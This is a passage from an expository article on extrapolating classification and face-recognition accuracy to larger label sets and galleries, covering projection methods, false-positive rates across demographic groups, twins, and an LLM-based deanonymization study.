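The inequality also holds for projections from larger tests. If accuracy with k₁ classes is A, then expected accuracy with k₂ classes is at least A^((k₂−1)/(k₁−1)), the value it would have if all items were equally hard. In the brain-scan study, accuracy was far above this minimum. For one of the two people scanned, Kay and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92 percent for sets of 100 photographs. Equal difficulty would imply 43 percent for sets of 1,000, but the program achieved 82 percent. Projecting from that 82 percent, again with equal difficulty, gives an accuracy of 10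 percent at about 12,000 photographs. Kay and colleagues averaged over scans of differing difficulty and estimated that accuracy would not fall to 10 percent until about 200 billion photographs.

The lower limit is useless for the company that found the right person in 96 percent of searches among 1,000 people. Its accuracy with a million people would be practically zero if all its probes were equally difficult, but about 96 percent if the 480 successful probes had no lookalikes. The company can narrow this range only by finding out how favorability is distributed among its probes.

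Testers can make a related mistake by pooling scores from different searches. A dark photograph, for example, may lower the scores of everyone in the gallery. The right person can still rank first in that search, but will seem to lose if a tester compares their score with those of wrong people in searches with brighter photographs. Tulyakov and Govindaraju, in *Predicting Performance in Large-Scale Identification Systems by Score Resampling*, warn that mixing scores this way leads testers to underestimate how often a system identifies people correctly.

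Phillips (1999), in *On Performance Statistics for Biometric Systems*, proved a related result for face recognition. The ordinary ROC curve, calculated from pairs of photographs, is a lower limit for the curve that shows how often the right person is among the top candidates in a search. Phillips also showed that the limit is tight, so it can't be raised without further assumptions.

Jensen's inequality causes the opposite error when a tester estimates each item's favorability separately. Suppose the tester runs the uniform classifier on 100 classes. Every item has a favorability of 0.99, so all items are equally difficult, but 37 percent of them beat all 99 wrong classes through luck in the draw of classes. If the tester records a favorability of 1 for those items and applies the formula, the projected accuracy for 1,000 classes is 37 percent. The true figure is 0.004 percent.

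Zheng and colleagues point out this upward bias in Kay and colleagues' method. Smoothing the scores of wrong classes usually biases the result downward, so the net bias depends on which error is larger. A developer who switches from a single average to item-by-item estimates may therefore replace an underestimate of accuracy with an overestimate.

### What it means for false positives and safety claims

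The same reasoning applies to searches for people who aren't enrolled. Let f be the false match rate for one particular stranger, the share of the population that this stranger's photograph would falsely match. In a random gallery of N people, the search returns nobody with probability (1 − f)^N, so:

FPIR = 1 − average of (1 − f)^N

The binomial formula uses the average FMR in place of f, so by Jensen's inequality it either overestimates FPIR or gets it exactly right. With an average FMR of one in a million and a million people enrolled, the formula gives an FPIR of 63 percent. But if all false matches come from 1 percent of strangers, each with an FMR of one in 10,000, the actual FPIR is only 1 percent, because those few strangers produce about 100 false matches each.

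Only differences among the people searched for reduce FPIR in this way. Some enrolled people may match many strangers, but if every stranger is equally likely to match them, f is the same for all strangers and the binomial formula is exact for a random gallery.

Biometrics researchers have nicknames for people who cause different kinds of error. "Sheep" are ordinary users, "goats" are people whom a system often fails to recognize, and "lambs" are people whom others easily match. In slides on how a system's accuracy on pairs relates to its accuracy in searches, Ross (2016) attributes gaps between the two to the mix of these groups in the population. Ross recommends reporting both results, and says any model that predicts one from the other should account for differences between people.

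For a safety claim about the average FPIR, assuming equal difficulty is cautious. If a developer uses a correct average FMR to project an FPIR of 1 percent, and the enrolled people are a random sample of the population, the expected FPIR is 1 percent or less. However, an operator who uses the binomial formula to set the threshold may set it higher than necessary, and the system will then miss enrolled people it could have found.

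But the average doesn't show whether the same people are wrongly matched repeatedly. Suppose ten agencies each hold an independently drawn database of a million people, and two systems both have an FPIR of 1 percent. With the first system, every stranger has the same false match rate. A stranger wrongly matched at one agency has a 1 percent chance of a false match at the next, and practically nobody is wrongly matched by all ten. With the second system, all the false matches come from the 1 percent of strangers who have very common faces, and those people are wrongly matched at nearly every agency.

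Missed identifications can also be concentrated in a few items. With 1,000 classes, the split classifier fails on the same 2 percent of items in almost every label set. If those items are hard because the photographs are blurred, an operator can take better ones. But if they are hard because of the people's faces, the system will fail on the same people each time they use it, even with new photographs. Average accuracy is 98 percent in both cases, so to tell them apart, testers have to check whether the failures recur across several photographs of each person.

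## How far an accuracy curve can be extended

A test on a small label set can't distinguish items that no wrong class outscores from items that a rare wrong class outscores. With 100 classes, a classifier is right every time on an item with a favorability of 1, and 99 percent of the time on an item with a favorability of 0.9999. With 100,000 classes, about ten wrong classes outscore the right one on the second item, and the classifier gets it right about once in 22,000 attempts.

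Testing more items would make the 99 percent figure more precise, but it wouldn't settle how accurate the classifier would be with more classes. Suppose a uniform classifier has a favorability of 0.9999 on every item, while a split classifier has a favorability of 1 on 99 percent of items and 0.9 on the rest. Both score 99 percent with 100 classes. With 100,000 classes, the uniform classifier scores almost zero and the split classifier still scores 99 percent. If the testers rescore the same items with only 50 of the 100 classes, the uniform classifier improves to 99.5 percent and the split classifier stays at about 99 percent. Projection methods depend on differences like this, but chance variation in which 100 classes the testers drew can easily hide a difference of half a point.

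Pooling comparisons across probes helps a little. A test of 1,000 people with one probe each makes about a million comparisons, so testers can detect an average loss rate of around one in a million. Zheng and colleagues limit their method to rates not much lower than that. But accuracy in a large gallery depends on whether the losses are spread over all the probes or come from a few, and testers can't tell which from a handful of losses.

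An item that loses to one wrong class in 5,000 will usually be classified correctly among 1,000 classes and misclassified among 10,000. The accuracy a classifier loses between those two sizes is therefore roughly the share of items that lose to between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 wrong classes. Extending the curve to 100,000 classes requires the share that lose to between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. A test with 1,000 classes contains few of the wrong classes that beat these items, so any projection has to assume what their share is.

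### Four ways to project

One test is enough to calculate a classifier's accuracy with fewer classes, provided that scores stay the same when the list of classes gets shorter. Suppose the right class for a photograph outscores 98 of the 99 wrong classes in a test. A random set of 50 classes that includes the right one also includes 49 of the wrong ones. The classifier gets the photograph right if the set leaves out the one higher-scoring class, which happens with probability 50/99, or about half the time. Zheng and colleagues average these probabilities over all items, for every size from two classes up to the number tested, to get a whole accuracy curve.

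Kay and colleagues smooth the wrong classes' scores into a curve using kernel density estimation (KDE), which replaces each score with a small bump and adds the bumps together. If the right class beat every wrong class in the test, its estimated chance of losing to a random wrong class comes entirely from the tails of the bumps, so that estimate depends heavily on how wide the analyst makes them. Slavutsky and Benjamini also found the method sensitive to rescaling, such as taking the logarithm of every score. This kind of rescaling changes neither the rankings nor the true accuracy, so a projection that changes with it partly reflects an arbitrary choice of scale.

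ClassExReg, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, uses the accuracy curve instead of the scores. It treats D(u), the share of items with a favorability of at most u, as a weighted sum of preset curves. Each preset curve implies an accuracy at every label-set size. The method fits the weights to the measured accuracies, then uses the same weights to project accuracy for larger label sets. It does not require the sum to be a valid distribution, and Slavutsky and Benjamini saw some of its projected accuracies rise as the number of classes grew.

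Slavutsky and Benjamini's own method, CleaneX, uses both the scores and the accuracies. A small neural network takes an item's right score and all its wrong scores and estimates the item's favorability, C. Training adjusts the network until the average of C^(k−1) matches the measured accuracy for every number of classes k within the test. The projection uses the same estimates of C and computes the same average for larger k, so the projected accuracy can only fall as classes are added.

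The fourth method needs the least data. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, project from accuracies at two or more gallery sizes, which can come from a published article. Their model began with exact matching, in which an attacker looks for a person in a dataset by details such as age, sex and postcode. People who share all those details form a group the attacker can't tell apart, so the attacker picks the right person from a group of four with probability 1/4. Accuracy in a gallery of n people is the number of different groups present, divided by n. If the attacker breaks ties at random, this is a special case of the C^(k−1) formula.

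Rocher and colleagues model how fast new groups turn up as the gallery grows with the Pitman-Yor process, a family of distributions that ecologists also use to model the number of species. Two numbers determine the curve. Entropy measures how finely the details divide the population on average, and tail complexity measures how heavy the tail of the group distribution is. Face recognition has no such groups in the strict sense, and they acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee there, so they rely on how well the curve fits.

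In one example, a technique identifies 99 percent of people in a gallery of 100 and 80 percent in a gallery of 1,000, and the model forecasts 21 percent for 10,000. A straight line against the logarithm of gallery size would give 61 percent. The forecast matches what would be expected if the population consisted of about 2,150 equally common groups, in which case an attacker could identify at most about 2,150 people, however large the gallery.

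A tester should also be suspicious of the numbers in this example. If people are a random sample and scores are fixed, accuracy of 99 percent among 100 people can't fall below about 90 percent among 1,000, which is the accuracy we would see if everyone were equally hard to identify. A tester who measured 80 percent couldn't resolve the discrepancy by choosing a different curve, and would have to consider whether chance explains the gap or whether the people in the larger gallery resemble one another more.

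### Errors by extrapolation ratio

The extrapolation ratio is the number of classes projected to, divided by the number tested. Zheng and colleagues measured how errors grow with this ratio, first in simulations. They drew classes as random points in ten dimensions, scattered items around them, and assigned each item to the nearest class, repeating this at several noise levels. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large misses, at the noise level where that method did worst. It also gives their results for real faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs. "Biased" and "unbiased" are two standard rules for choosing the width of the bumps in KDE.

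| Classes tested → projected | Ratio | ClassExReg | KDE, biased rule | KDE, unbiased rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 500 → 1,000 | 2 | 3.2 points | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Simulation, 500 → 2,000 | 4 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Simulation, 500 → 5,000 | 10 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Simulation, 500 → 10,000 | 20 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| Simulation, 5,000 → 10,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Simulation, 5,000 → 100,000 | 20 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
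| Faces, 400 → 1,672 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Faces, 200 → 1,672 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Faces, 100 → 1,672 | 16.7 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 8.2 |

In the simulations, ClassExReg's error triples as the ratio goes from 2 to 20 if it starts from 500 classes, and grows sixfold if it starts from 5,000. At a ratio of 2, testing 5,000 classes instead of 500 cuts the error from 3.2 points to 0.9.

KDE is less predictable. Starting from 500 classes, its error shrinks as the ratio grows, probably because its upward and downward biases come closer to canceling at the larger sizes. But starting from 5,000 classes, its error under the unbiased rule is three times as large at a ratio of 20 as at a ratio of 2, so a good result at one size is weak evidence that KDE will do well at another. On faces, KDE did better than ClassExReg under both rules at all three sizes. The biased rule did best each time, even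 though it was the worst of the three methods in three of the four simulations that started from 500 classes, so a developer can't rely on simulations to choose a method for real data.

These errors matter more when the accuracy is high. An error of three percentage points is minor for a classifier that is right 45 percent of the time, but if a face search is predicted to fail in 4 percent of cases, the same error could mean that it fails in 7 percent.

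Slavutsky and Benjamini compared CleaneX with both older methods on three real datasets, repeating each test 50 times with different classes. They projected from 10 categories to 100 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small color images of everyday objects and animals; from 200 people to 1,672 on the same face collection; and from 200 photographs to 1,000 on Kay and colleagues' brain scans. CleaneX's error was smaller than ClassExReg's by 18 percent on the images, 32 percent on the faces and 22 percent on the scans. It was also smaller than KDE's by 7 percent on the images and 73 percent on the scans, but on the faces KDE's error was 38 percent smaller.

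In most of Slavutsky and Benjamini's simulations, the median error for a projection from 100 classes to 2,000 was below five points. They averaged the error over every size from two classes to the target, including sizes the test covered and those just beyond, which are easy to predict. The error at the target size is therefore probably larger. They conclude that researchers can now "reliably estimate" a system's accuracy from a subset of its classes. Their evidence supports this for label sets of up to 2,000 classes and up to about 20 times the size of the subset. They also identify the sampling of classes as a considerable source of noise. If the classes in the test happen to be easier than average, the measured curve starts too high, which is hard to detect with any method.

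Rocher and colleagues tested much larger ratios. They collected 476 accuracy curves, 58 of them from machine-learning systems that identify people by their faces, movements, phone contacts or writing. For each curve, they hid everything above a certain gallery size and projected the accuracy at the full size. The table gives the errors for the machine-learning systems, along with the errors of two other curves and a random guess.

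| Share of the full gallery used | Ratio | Pitman-Yor | Exponential | Polynomial | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 23.4 points | 34.0 | 38.6 | 28.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 18.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 25.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 26.2 | 19.1 |
| 100% | 1 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 17.2 |

The Pitman-Yor curve is the best of the three at every ratio, but at a ratio of 1,000 it is only five points better than guessing. A company would be projecting at that ratio if it tested its face search on 1,000 people and sold it to a police force that needed to search a million. Even when fitted to the whole curve, the model is off by 6.0 points, so its shape is only roughly right for these systems. Rocher and colleagues give an error of 5.1 points in their introduction for galleries ten times larger, but that figure is for exact matching, and the error for machine-learning systems is twice as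 large.

Their results are even worse for the curves that other researchers have used. The polynomial does worse than random guessing in all three projections, and the exponential does at ratios of 100 and 1,000. According to Rocher and colleagues, NIST has used exponential curves to forecast face recognition accuracy, and Friedman and colleagues have used polynomials.

Rocher and colleagues then project further than their own tests reach. They use results for Google's FaceNet in galleries of up to a million faces to forecast that it would identify 62 percent of people among all 7.53 billion then alive, a ratio of about 7,500 between that population and the largest gallery. Given an error of 23 points at a ratio of 1,000, the forecast shows little more than that FaceNet's accuracy fell slowly as galleries grew to a million faces.

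### Curves that agree until the data end

Algorithms with similar accuracy in a small gallery can differ widely in a large one. In the 2015 MegaFace tests, the algorithms that scored above 95 percent with ten distractors differed by up to 40 points with a million. Testing with ten distractors was equivalent to the standard face recognition benchmark of the time, so that benchmark gave almost no indication of which algorithms would stay accurate in a larger gallery. An earlier version of the study, *MegaFace* (Miller, Brossard and colleagues, 2015), reports that FaceNet still found 75 percent of people among a million distractors, while the performance of most other algorithms dropped by 70 percent. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues repeated the tests with photographs of people at different ages. The algorithms were less accurate with ten distractors, and the differences between them widened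 even more as the gallery grew.

The MegaFace figures no longer reflect how accurate face recognition is. NIST later found error rates below 0.2 percent for the most accurate algorithms on good portraits in galleries of 12 million people. But it is still hard to tell algorithms apart in a small test, and it gets harder as algorithms improve, because they make fewer errors from which to estimate a curve.

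The simplest projection extends accuracy as a straight line against the logarithm of the gallery size, the pattern that Vareto and colleagues found in face search. A straight line means that every tenfold band of rarity holds the same share of items. A power law, in which accuracy falls by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in gallery size, means that each band holds a fixed fraction of the items that have not yet failed. An exponential means that the remaining items are all about equally hard, so most of them fail within the same band or two.

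A straight line can't be extended forever, because it eventually falls below zero. More flexible curves have the same problem. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, matched people's location records and grocery purchases across datasets. They found that a third-order polynomial in the logarithm of the dataset's size fitted their accuracies almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. They took this, along with the flattening of the curve, as a strong sign that accuracy would stay high in most practical settings. But a third-order polynomial has four adjustable numbers and can closely fit almost any smooth curve. The R² measures the fit only at the sizes they tested. Beyond those sizes, the polynomial must eventually rise above 100 percent or fall below zero.

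Results from large language models, programs trained on text that can summarize and compare writing, show how far the forms can diverge. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The account holders had linked the two publicly, and the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. The system could decline to answer, and the researchers set its threshold so that 90 percent of the answers it gave were right. At that threshold, they measured recall, the share of people it correctly matched.

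With 10 candidate accounts, recall was 90.0 percent. It fell to 82.0 percent with 100 candidates, 68.3 with 1,000, 63.2 with 10,000, 59.0 with 30,000 and 55.2 with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues drew a straight line through these six results. The table compares that line with a power law through the same six results and an exponential through only the two largest pools, because no exponential comes close to all six.

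| Curve | Recall at 89,000 (measured: 55%) | At 1 million | At 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log N | 54% | 45% | 27% |
| Power law | 55% | 49% | 38% |
| Exponential | 55% | 20% | 0% |

All three curves are within about a point of the measured recall at 89,000 candidates. At 100 million candidates, their projections range from zero to 38 percent. A Pitman-Yor curve with a tail complexity of 1 is almost exactly a power law, and its projections here are within a point of the power law's.

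The results at small sizes are strong evidence against the exponential, but they barely distinguish the straight line from the power law. The choice between those two matters at fewer candidates for a simpler version of the system, which only compares numerical summaries of the profiles. The straight line reaches zero at about 7 million candidates, so Lermen and colleagues project a recall of zero at 10 million. A power law fitted to the same results gives a recall of 17 percent at 10 million.

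### A projection to a million Reddit users

In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues projected how well the system would match Reddit users in a pool of a million candidates. They split each user's comments into an earlier and a later half, a year apart, and had the system find the later half that belonged to each earlier one. The test had 5,000 users to find and 10,000 candidates. The researchers also measured recall in smaller pools, drew a line through the results for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, and extended it to a million, where it gives a recall of about 35 percent at 90 percent precision. They describe the extrapolation as coarse and tell readers to allow for large margins of error.

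Three results provide very little support for a line. A line has two adjustable numbers, so it can fit any two of the results exactly, and only the third tests it. The results are also not independent, because each smaller pool was part of the larger ones and the users to find were the same. Lermen and colleagues drew the smaller pools three times, which reduces the effect of chance in choosing distractors but adds no information about larger pools.

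Their LinkedIn experiment offers a better test, because its largest pool was nearly nine times the size of the largest Reddit pool. A line through its results for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates projects a recall of 53 percent at 89,000, and the measured recall was 55 percent. A line through only the three smallest pools projects 48 percent at 89,000, which is 89 times the size of the largest of those three. Both projections were too low, by two and seven points. These results support using a straight line up to about 100,000 candidates. They give weaker support for extending one to a million on Reddit, where the researchers used a different procedure and different text.

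The Reddit procedure also gives a reason to expect the line to bend. The system first ranks all candidates by the similarity of their numerical summaries, and a language model then picks one from the top 15. In the pool of 10,000, about 80 percent of true matches made this shortlist. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 outscores one true match in the first ranking, and only one in 100,000 outscores another. In a pool of 10,000, both matches rank at or near the top. In a pool of a million, about 100 strangers outscore the first match, so it misses the shortlist, while about ten outscore the second, so it usually makes the shortlist. Recall at a million candidates depends on how many true matches are of each kind, which is hard to measure with a pool of 10,000. A longer shortlist would help, and the LinkedIn experiment used the top 100.

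The last step further complicates the projection because whether the system accepts a match depends on the other users it is trying to identify. A language model compares the proposed matches in pairs, and the system uses the results to rank them and keeps the most convincing. The cutoff for accepting a match also changes as the pool grows, because precision is held at 90 percent. The C^(k−1) formula describes neither effect, and no theory supports the line, which was fitted to only three results.

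Rocher and colleagues' typical error for machine-learning systems at a ratio of 100 was 18 points. With an error of that size, recall on Reddit could be anywhere from 17 to 53 percent. Any value in that range would support Lermen and colleagues' broader conclusion that such attacks would succeed fairly often even among a million candidates. That conclusion assumes that every user they search for is among the candidates.

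Lermen and colleagues left out their smallest pool, of ten candidates, to avoid overestimating the attack's accuracy. That is cautious for a claim about what the system can do. But higher accuracy here means greater danger, so an underestimate is more worrying for someone using the projection to decide whether anonymous accounts are safe. The line underestimated accuracy on LinkedIn.

### Projecting from half the classes to all of them

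A developer can check a projection method without collecting more data by hiding half of the tested classes, projecting from the other half to the full number, and comparing the result with the measured accuracy. Zheng and colleagues use this check to choose the preset curves in ClassExReg. They repeat it with many random halves and keep the set of curves with the smallest error before projecting to more classes than were tested.

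The check can catch a method that fails on the data at hand, such as KDE with badly chosen bumps. But it tests a ratio of only 2, which gives little information about the error at larger ratios, and it can't detect an accuracy curve that bends only beyond the largest size tested.

Suppose that half of a system's probes have no rivals, and each probe in the other half matches one wrong person in 100,000 better than the right one. The system scores 99.88 percent with 250 people, 99.75 percent with 500 and 99.50 percent with 1,000. A developer who plots accuracy against the logarithm of the number of people and draws a straight line through the first two results projects 99.63 percent for 1,000 people. This is about an eighth of a point too high, an error most developers would accept. A line through the results for 500 and 1,000 projects 97 percent for a million people. The true accuracy is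 50 percent, because each probe in the harder half then has about ten wrong people who outscore the right one.

The developer can make the check harder by projecting from 10 people to 1,000, a ratio of 100. A curve that fails this check is not worth extending. In this example, though, a straight line would pass again, with a projected accuracy within about half a point of the true one, because the system makes hardly any errors at either size. The developer would learn more by adding candidates. With 20,000 people in the gallery, accuracy would fall to about 91 percent, showing that the line was wrong.

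## Whether the tested classes represent the ones added later

Adding candidates to a test helps only if they resemble those the system will search in use. A developer might test a face search on a gallery of 20,000 unrelated adults and then sell it to a school district, whose gallery will include thousands of brothers and sisters. The test's accuracy curve comes from a different kind of gallery, and a better formula for extending the curve won't correct that mismatch.

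### What random sampling of classes requires

Statisticians call the tested and added classes exchangeable if swapping classes between the two groups would not systematically change the results. A developer with the full list of 10,000 categories can guarantee this by choosing the 100 test categories at random. Often there is no such list, because the customer will keep enrolling people or adding products for years after the test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of random draws is only approximately true, since people often choose at least some labels by hand.

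Each tested class should be typical, and the tested classes should also resemble one another as often as randomly drawn classes would. The earlier classifier, which guesses between the two members of each of its 5,000 pairs of lookalikes, shows why. If a test builder takes one class from each of 100 pairs, every class is as typical as any other, but none has its lookalike in the test, so the classifier scores 100 percent. It would still score 100 percent if the builder took one class from all 5,000 pairs. If the 5,000 classes were instead drawn at random, about half would have their lookalike present and the classifier would score about 75 percent, so enlarging a random test would reveal the problem.

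Benchmark builders have good reason to keep their classes distinct, because people make labeling mistakes when classes are nearly identical. They also need several pictures of each class, which excludes rare classes. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023) note in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* that developers often choose classes for convenience. In their experiments, they left out butterfly species with fewer than five images and celebrities with fewer than three. This is sensible for an experiment, but a field guide app would also have to identify the rare butterflies.

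A projection can also be too pessimistic, as when a developer tests a classifier on 100 dog breeds and the customer then adds thousands of kinds of furniture and vehicles.

### False matches within and between groups

In face search, the effect of unrepresentative classes can be calculated. NIST extends the single-FMR formula to a gallery that contains several demographic groups. As long as the rates are low, the FPIR for strangers from group i is approximately:

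FPIR for group i = FMR(i,1) × n₁ + FMR(i,2) × n₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of enrolled people from group 1, and FMR(i,1) is the false match rate between people from group i and people from group 1. So each group's FPIR is a sum over everyone its members could falsely match.

Suppose a gallery holds 9,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B. The FMR is one in a million within A, one in 100,000 within B, and one in 10 million between the groups. For a stranger from A, the A members contribute 0.9 percent to the sum and the B members contribute 0.01 percent. The table shows the effect of adding another 10,000 people.

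| Gallery | FPIR for group A | FPIR for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 9,000 A and 1,000 B | 0.91% | 1.1% |
| After adding 9,000 A and 1,000 B | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| After adding 10,000 A | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| After adding 10,000 B | 1.0% | 11% |

The gallery doubles in all three cases. Only when the new people have the same mix as the old ones does FPIR double for both groups, as the single-FMR formula projects. If they all come from B, a stranger from A is hardly affected, while the FPIR for B rises tenfold. (The sum slightly overstates high rates. Without the approximation, the last figure is 10.5 percent.)

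A developer who checks only the average may not notice this. If 90 percent of searches are for people from A, the average FPIR is 0.92 percent in the original gallery, and the single-FMR formula projects 1.84 percent for a gallery twice the size. After the operator adds 10,000 people from B, the true average is 1.95 percent, so the projection looks accurate. But searches for people from B, a tenth of the total, now produce more than half of the false positives. If that share rises to 55 percent as the gallery changes, the average FPIR rises to 6.2 percent.

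NIST describes two extreme cases. Under broad homogeneity, every pair of groups has the same FMR, so a stranger's FPIR doesn't depend on who joins the gallery, and the formula reduces to N × FMR. Engineers widely believe this holds for fingerprints and irises. Under narrow homogeneity, false matches happen only within groups, at the same rate in each. A stranger's FPIR then depends only on how many people from the stranger's own group are enrolled.

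Faces fall in between. NIST notes that false matches between groups are common enough to matter, such as those between males and females aged 12 to 20. The formula doesn't apply to algorithms that keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) steady as the gallery grows. NIST says these algorithms also reduce the differences between groups.

### How much group membership affects face scores

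*Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) compared images of 333 volunteers using five commercial face recognition algorithms and one iris algorithm. All five face algorithms gave higher scores to pairs of different people who shared a gender and race, but the iris algorithm did not. Howard and colleagues call the pattern in faces "broad homogeneity," which is nearly the opposite of what NIST means by the term.

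To measure the effect, the researchers split each algorithm's scores into 333 separate patterns of variation and checked which patterns sorted people by race and gender. An average of 14 patterns did so for the face algorithms, compared with about three expected by chance. Race and gender accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in face scores and less than 2 percent in iris scores.

Even 10 percent of the variation can matter, because false matches come from the highest scores, where a small shift has a large effect. Suppose that scores for different people follow normal distributions with the same spread, that half of all pairs share a group, and that sharing a group explains 10 percent of the variation. Same-group pairs then score only two-thirds of a standard deviation higher on average, but at a threshold with an overall FMR of one in a million, they falsely match about 30 times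 as often as other pairs. Howard and colleagues measured variation differently, so this ratio is only an illustration.

They also recalculated the scores without the patterns linked to race and gender. This narrowed the gap between the scores of same-group and different-group pairs, but also the gap between the scores of right and wrong people. Developers could probably make their algorithms less sensitive to who is in the gallery, with some loss of accuracy.

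Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, tested the group formula on real searches. They used ArcFace, an open-source face recognition system, with photographs of about 13,000 people, and set the threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.1 percent. That threshold gave an FMR of 0.414 percent among women, 0.115 percent among men and 0.031 percent between women and men. They then searched galleries of up to 2,000 people that were 10 to 90 percent women.

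In a balanced gallery, women had a higher FPIR than men. When men made up 75 percent of the gallery, the two rates were nearly the same, and at 90 percent men had the higher rate. A developer who knew only that the system confuses women more often than men would have wrongly predicted a higher rate for women in the 90 percent gallery.

The formula predicted the ratio between two groups' false positive identification rates (FPIRs) well but the rates themselves poorly. For women searched in a gallery of 2,000 that was 25 percent female, it gives an FPIR of 92 percent, but the measured rate was 24 points lower. Jensen's inequality would explain an overestimate, because some women resemble many more people than others do.

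For light-skinned people, the formula gave an FPIR that was up to 13.7 points too low. Differences between the people searched for can't explain this error. In a gallery of 2,000 that was 90 percent light-skinned, the measured rates for pairs imply an average of 0.39 false matches per search. If the gallery held one photograph per person, at most 39 percent of searches could return a false match, yet FPIR was about 46 percent. The FMR from the pairs must have been too low for the comparisons made in the searches. Drozdowski and colleagues, who had already removed twins, suggest that the dataset may contain chance lookalikes. Their pairs and searches came from the same collection, so a developer who measures FMR on one population and searches another should expect larger discrepancies.

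The ranking of groups can also change between pair comparisons and searches. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) used three open-source algorithms to measure how far apart the scores of right and wrong people were in four groups. The separation was smallest for white women in pair comparisons and for Black women in searches. When the researchers used 2,797 people per group, with one stored photograph each, the order in searches stayed the same but the differences shrank, so part of the original gap came from unequal numbers. *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification* (2022) separates the effects of an uneven gallery from those of uneven training data, and recommends that auditors control for each.

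### Twins and other close relatives

Pairs of identical twins have an extremely high FMR. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested algorithms on 698 pairs of twins for NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. They set the threshold so that unrelated people of the same sex falsely matched once in 10,000 comparisons. At that threshold, five of the most accurate algorithms falsely matched identical twins in more than 99 percent of comparisons and fraternal twins of the same sex in 78 to 85 percent.

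Algorithms that did better on ordinary police portraits did no better on twins. Hanaoka and colleagues found that a threshold high enough to separate twins would make the algorithms miss too many genuine matches to be useful in practice.

Twins raise FPIR more when a larger share of the population is enrolled. Suppose four people in 1,000 have an identical twin and a gallery holds 1,000 people drawn at random from a country of 50 million. The chance that a stranger's twin is enrolled is one in 50,000, so twins add less than 0.00001 percentage points to FPIR. If the gallery holds half the country, the chance is one in two and twins add 0.2 points, which alone would put an operator over a target FPIR of 0.1 percent.

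Both of these galleries are random samples, and N × FMR would give the right answer if the FMR included twins. But twins add only about one in 12 billion to the FMR, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. A school's gallery isn't a random sample, because twins usually attend the same school, and so do other siblings. Other siblings share as many genes as fraternal twins do, so they probably also match often, though a difference in age should lower their scores.

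Newer systems still have trouble with twins. In *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins*, Zang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected photographs of 80 sets of celebrity twins and arranged them into 21,120 pairs. Half of the pairs show the same person twice and half show both twins, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Twelve open-source systems classified 73 to 77 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with about 97 percent on standard face tests. These results look better than NIST's mainly because Zang and colleagues chose each threshold using other twins, while NIST used a threshold suited to the general population.

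Over half of the twins have a mole, freckle or other mark that distinguishes them. Zang and colleagues digitally erased the mark from photographs of three sets of twins and found that the scores hardly changed, so the system they tested wasn't using it. One explanation they offer is that probably far fewer than 1 percent of the people in the training data are identical twins, so training does little to teach a network the details that distinguish such similar faces. Based on experience with sunglasses and beards, they estimate that developers might need 60,000 to 200,000 sets of twins to train a system that handles twins well.

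Even this collection probably makes the task look easier than it is. The researchers kept only twins they could label with confidence, which favored those with visible marks or different careers. They also needed at least 12 photographs of each twin, which favored famous twins.

### Siblings and strangers among categories

Objects, species and diseases also come in families. A chest X-ray classifier is more likely to confuse two kinds of pneumonia than to confuse pneumonia with a broken rib. In 2010, Deng, Berg, Li and Fei-Fei tested classifiers on more than 10,000 image categories, far more than researchers had tried before. They found that a comparison of methods on a few hundred categories didn't necessarily hold for thousands. They also found that the difficulty of telling categories apart was closely related to their positions in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy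 of meanings. Their accuracy figures are long out of date, but developers still face the same difficulty when they add closely related categories.

The favorability formula can be extended to families by giving each item one favorability against siblings, the other classes in its family, and another against strangers, the classes outside it. The chance that the right class wins is:

(favorability against siblings)^(number of siblings) × (favorability against strangers)^(number of strangers)

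Suppose that, for a photograph of a husky, a classifier scores one in 100 other dog breeds and one in 10,000 categories that aren't dogs higher than the correct label. In a test with 100 categories, including husky and five other breeds, it has a 94 percent chance of labeling the photograph correctly. Adding 100 categories that aren't dogs lowers this to 93 percent, while adding 100 dog breeds lowers it to 34 percent. A developer who assumes that the new categories have the same mix as the old ones would project 89 percent, which is wrong in both cases.

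Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much results depend on which unfamiliar categories a classifier is tested on. They used images whose correct category was missing from the label set, as in a face search for someone who isn't enrolled, rather than adding categories to the set. Among the test images that earlier reviewers couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1k, a standard image collection, they identified 655 that show objects from 522 other categories. In 55 percent of these images, the object was a close sibling of the category in the original label, such as a different breed.

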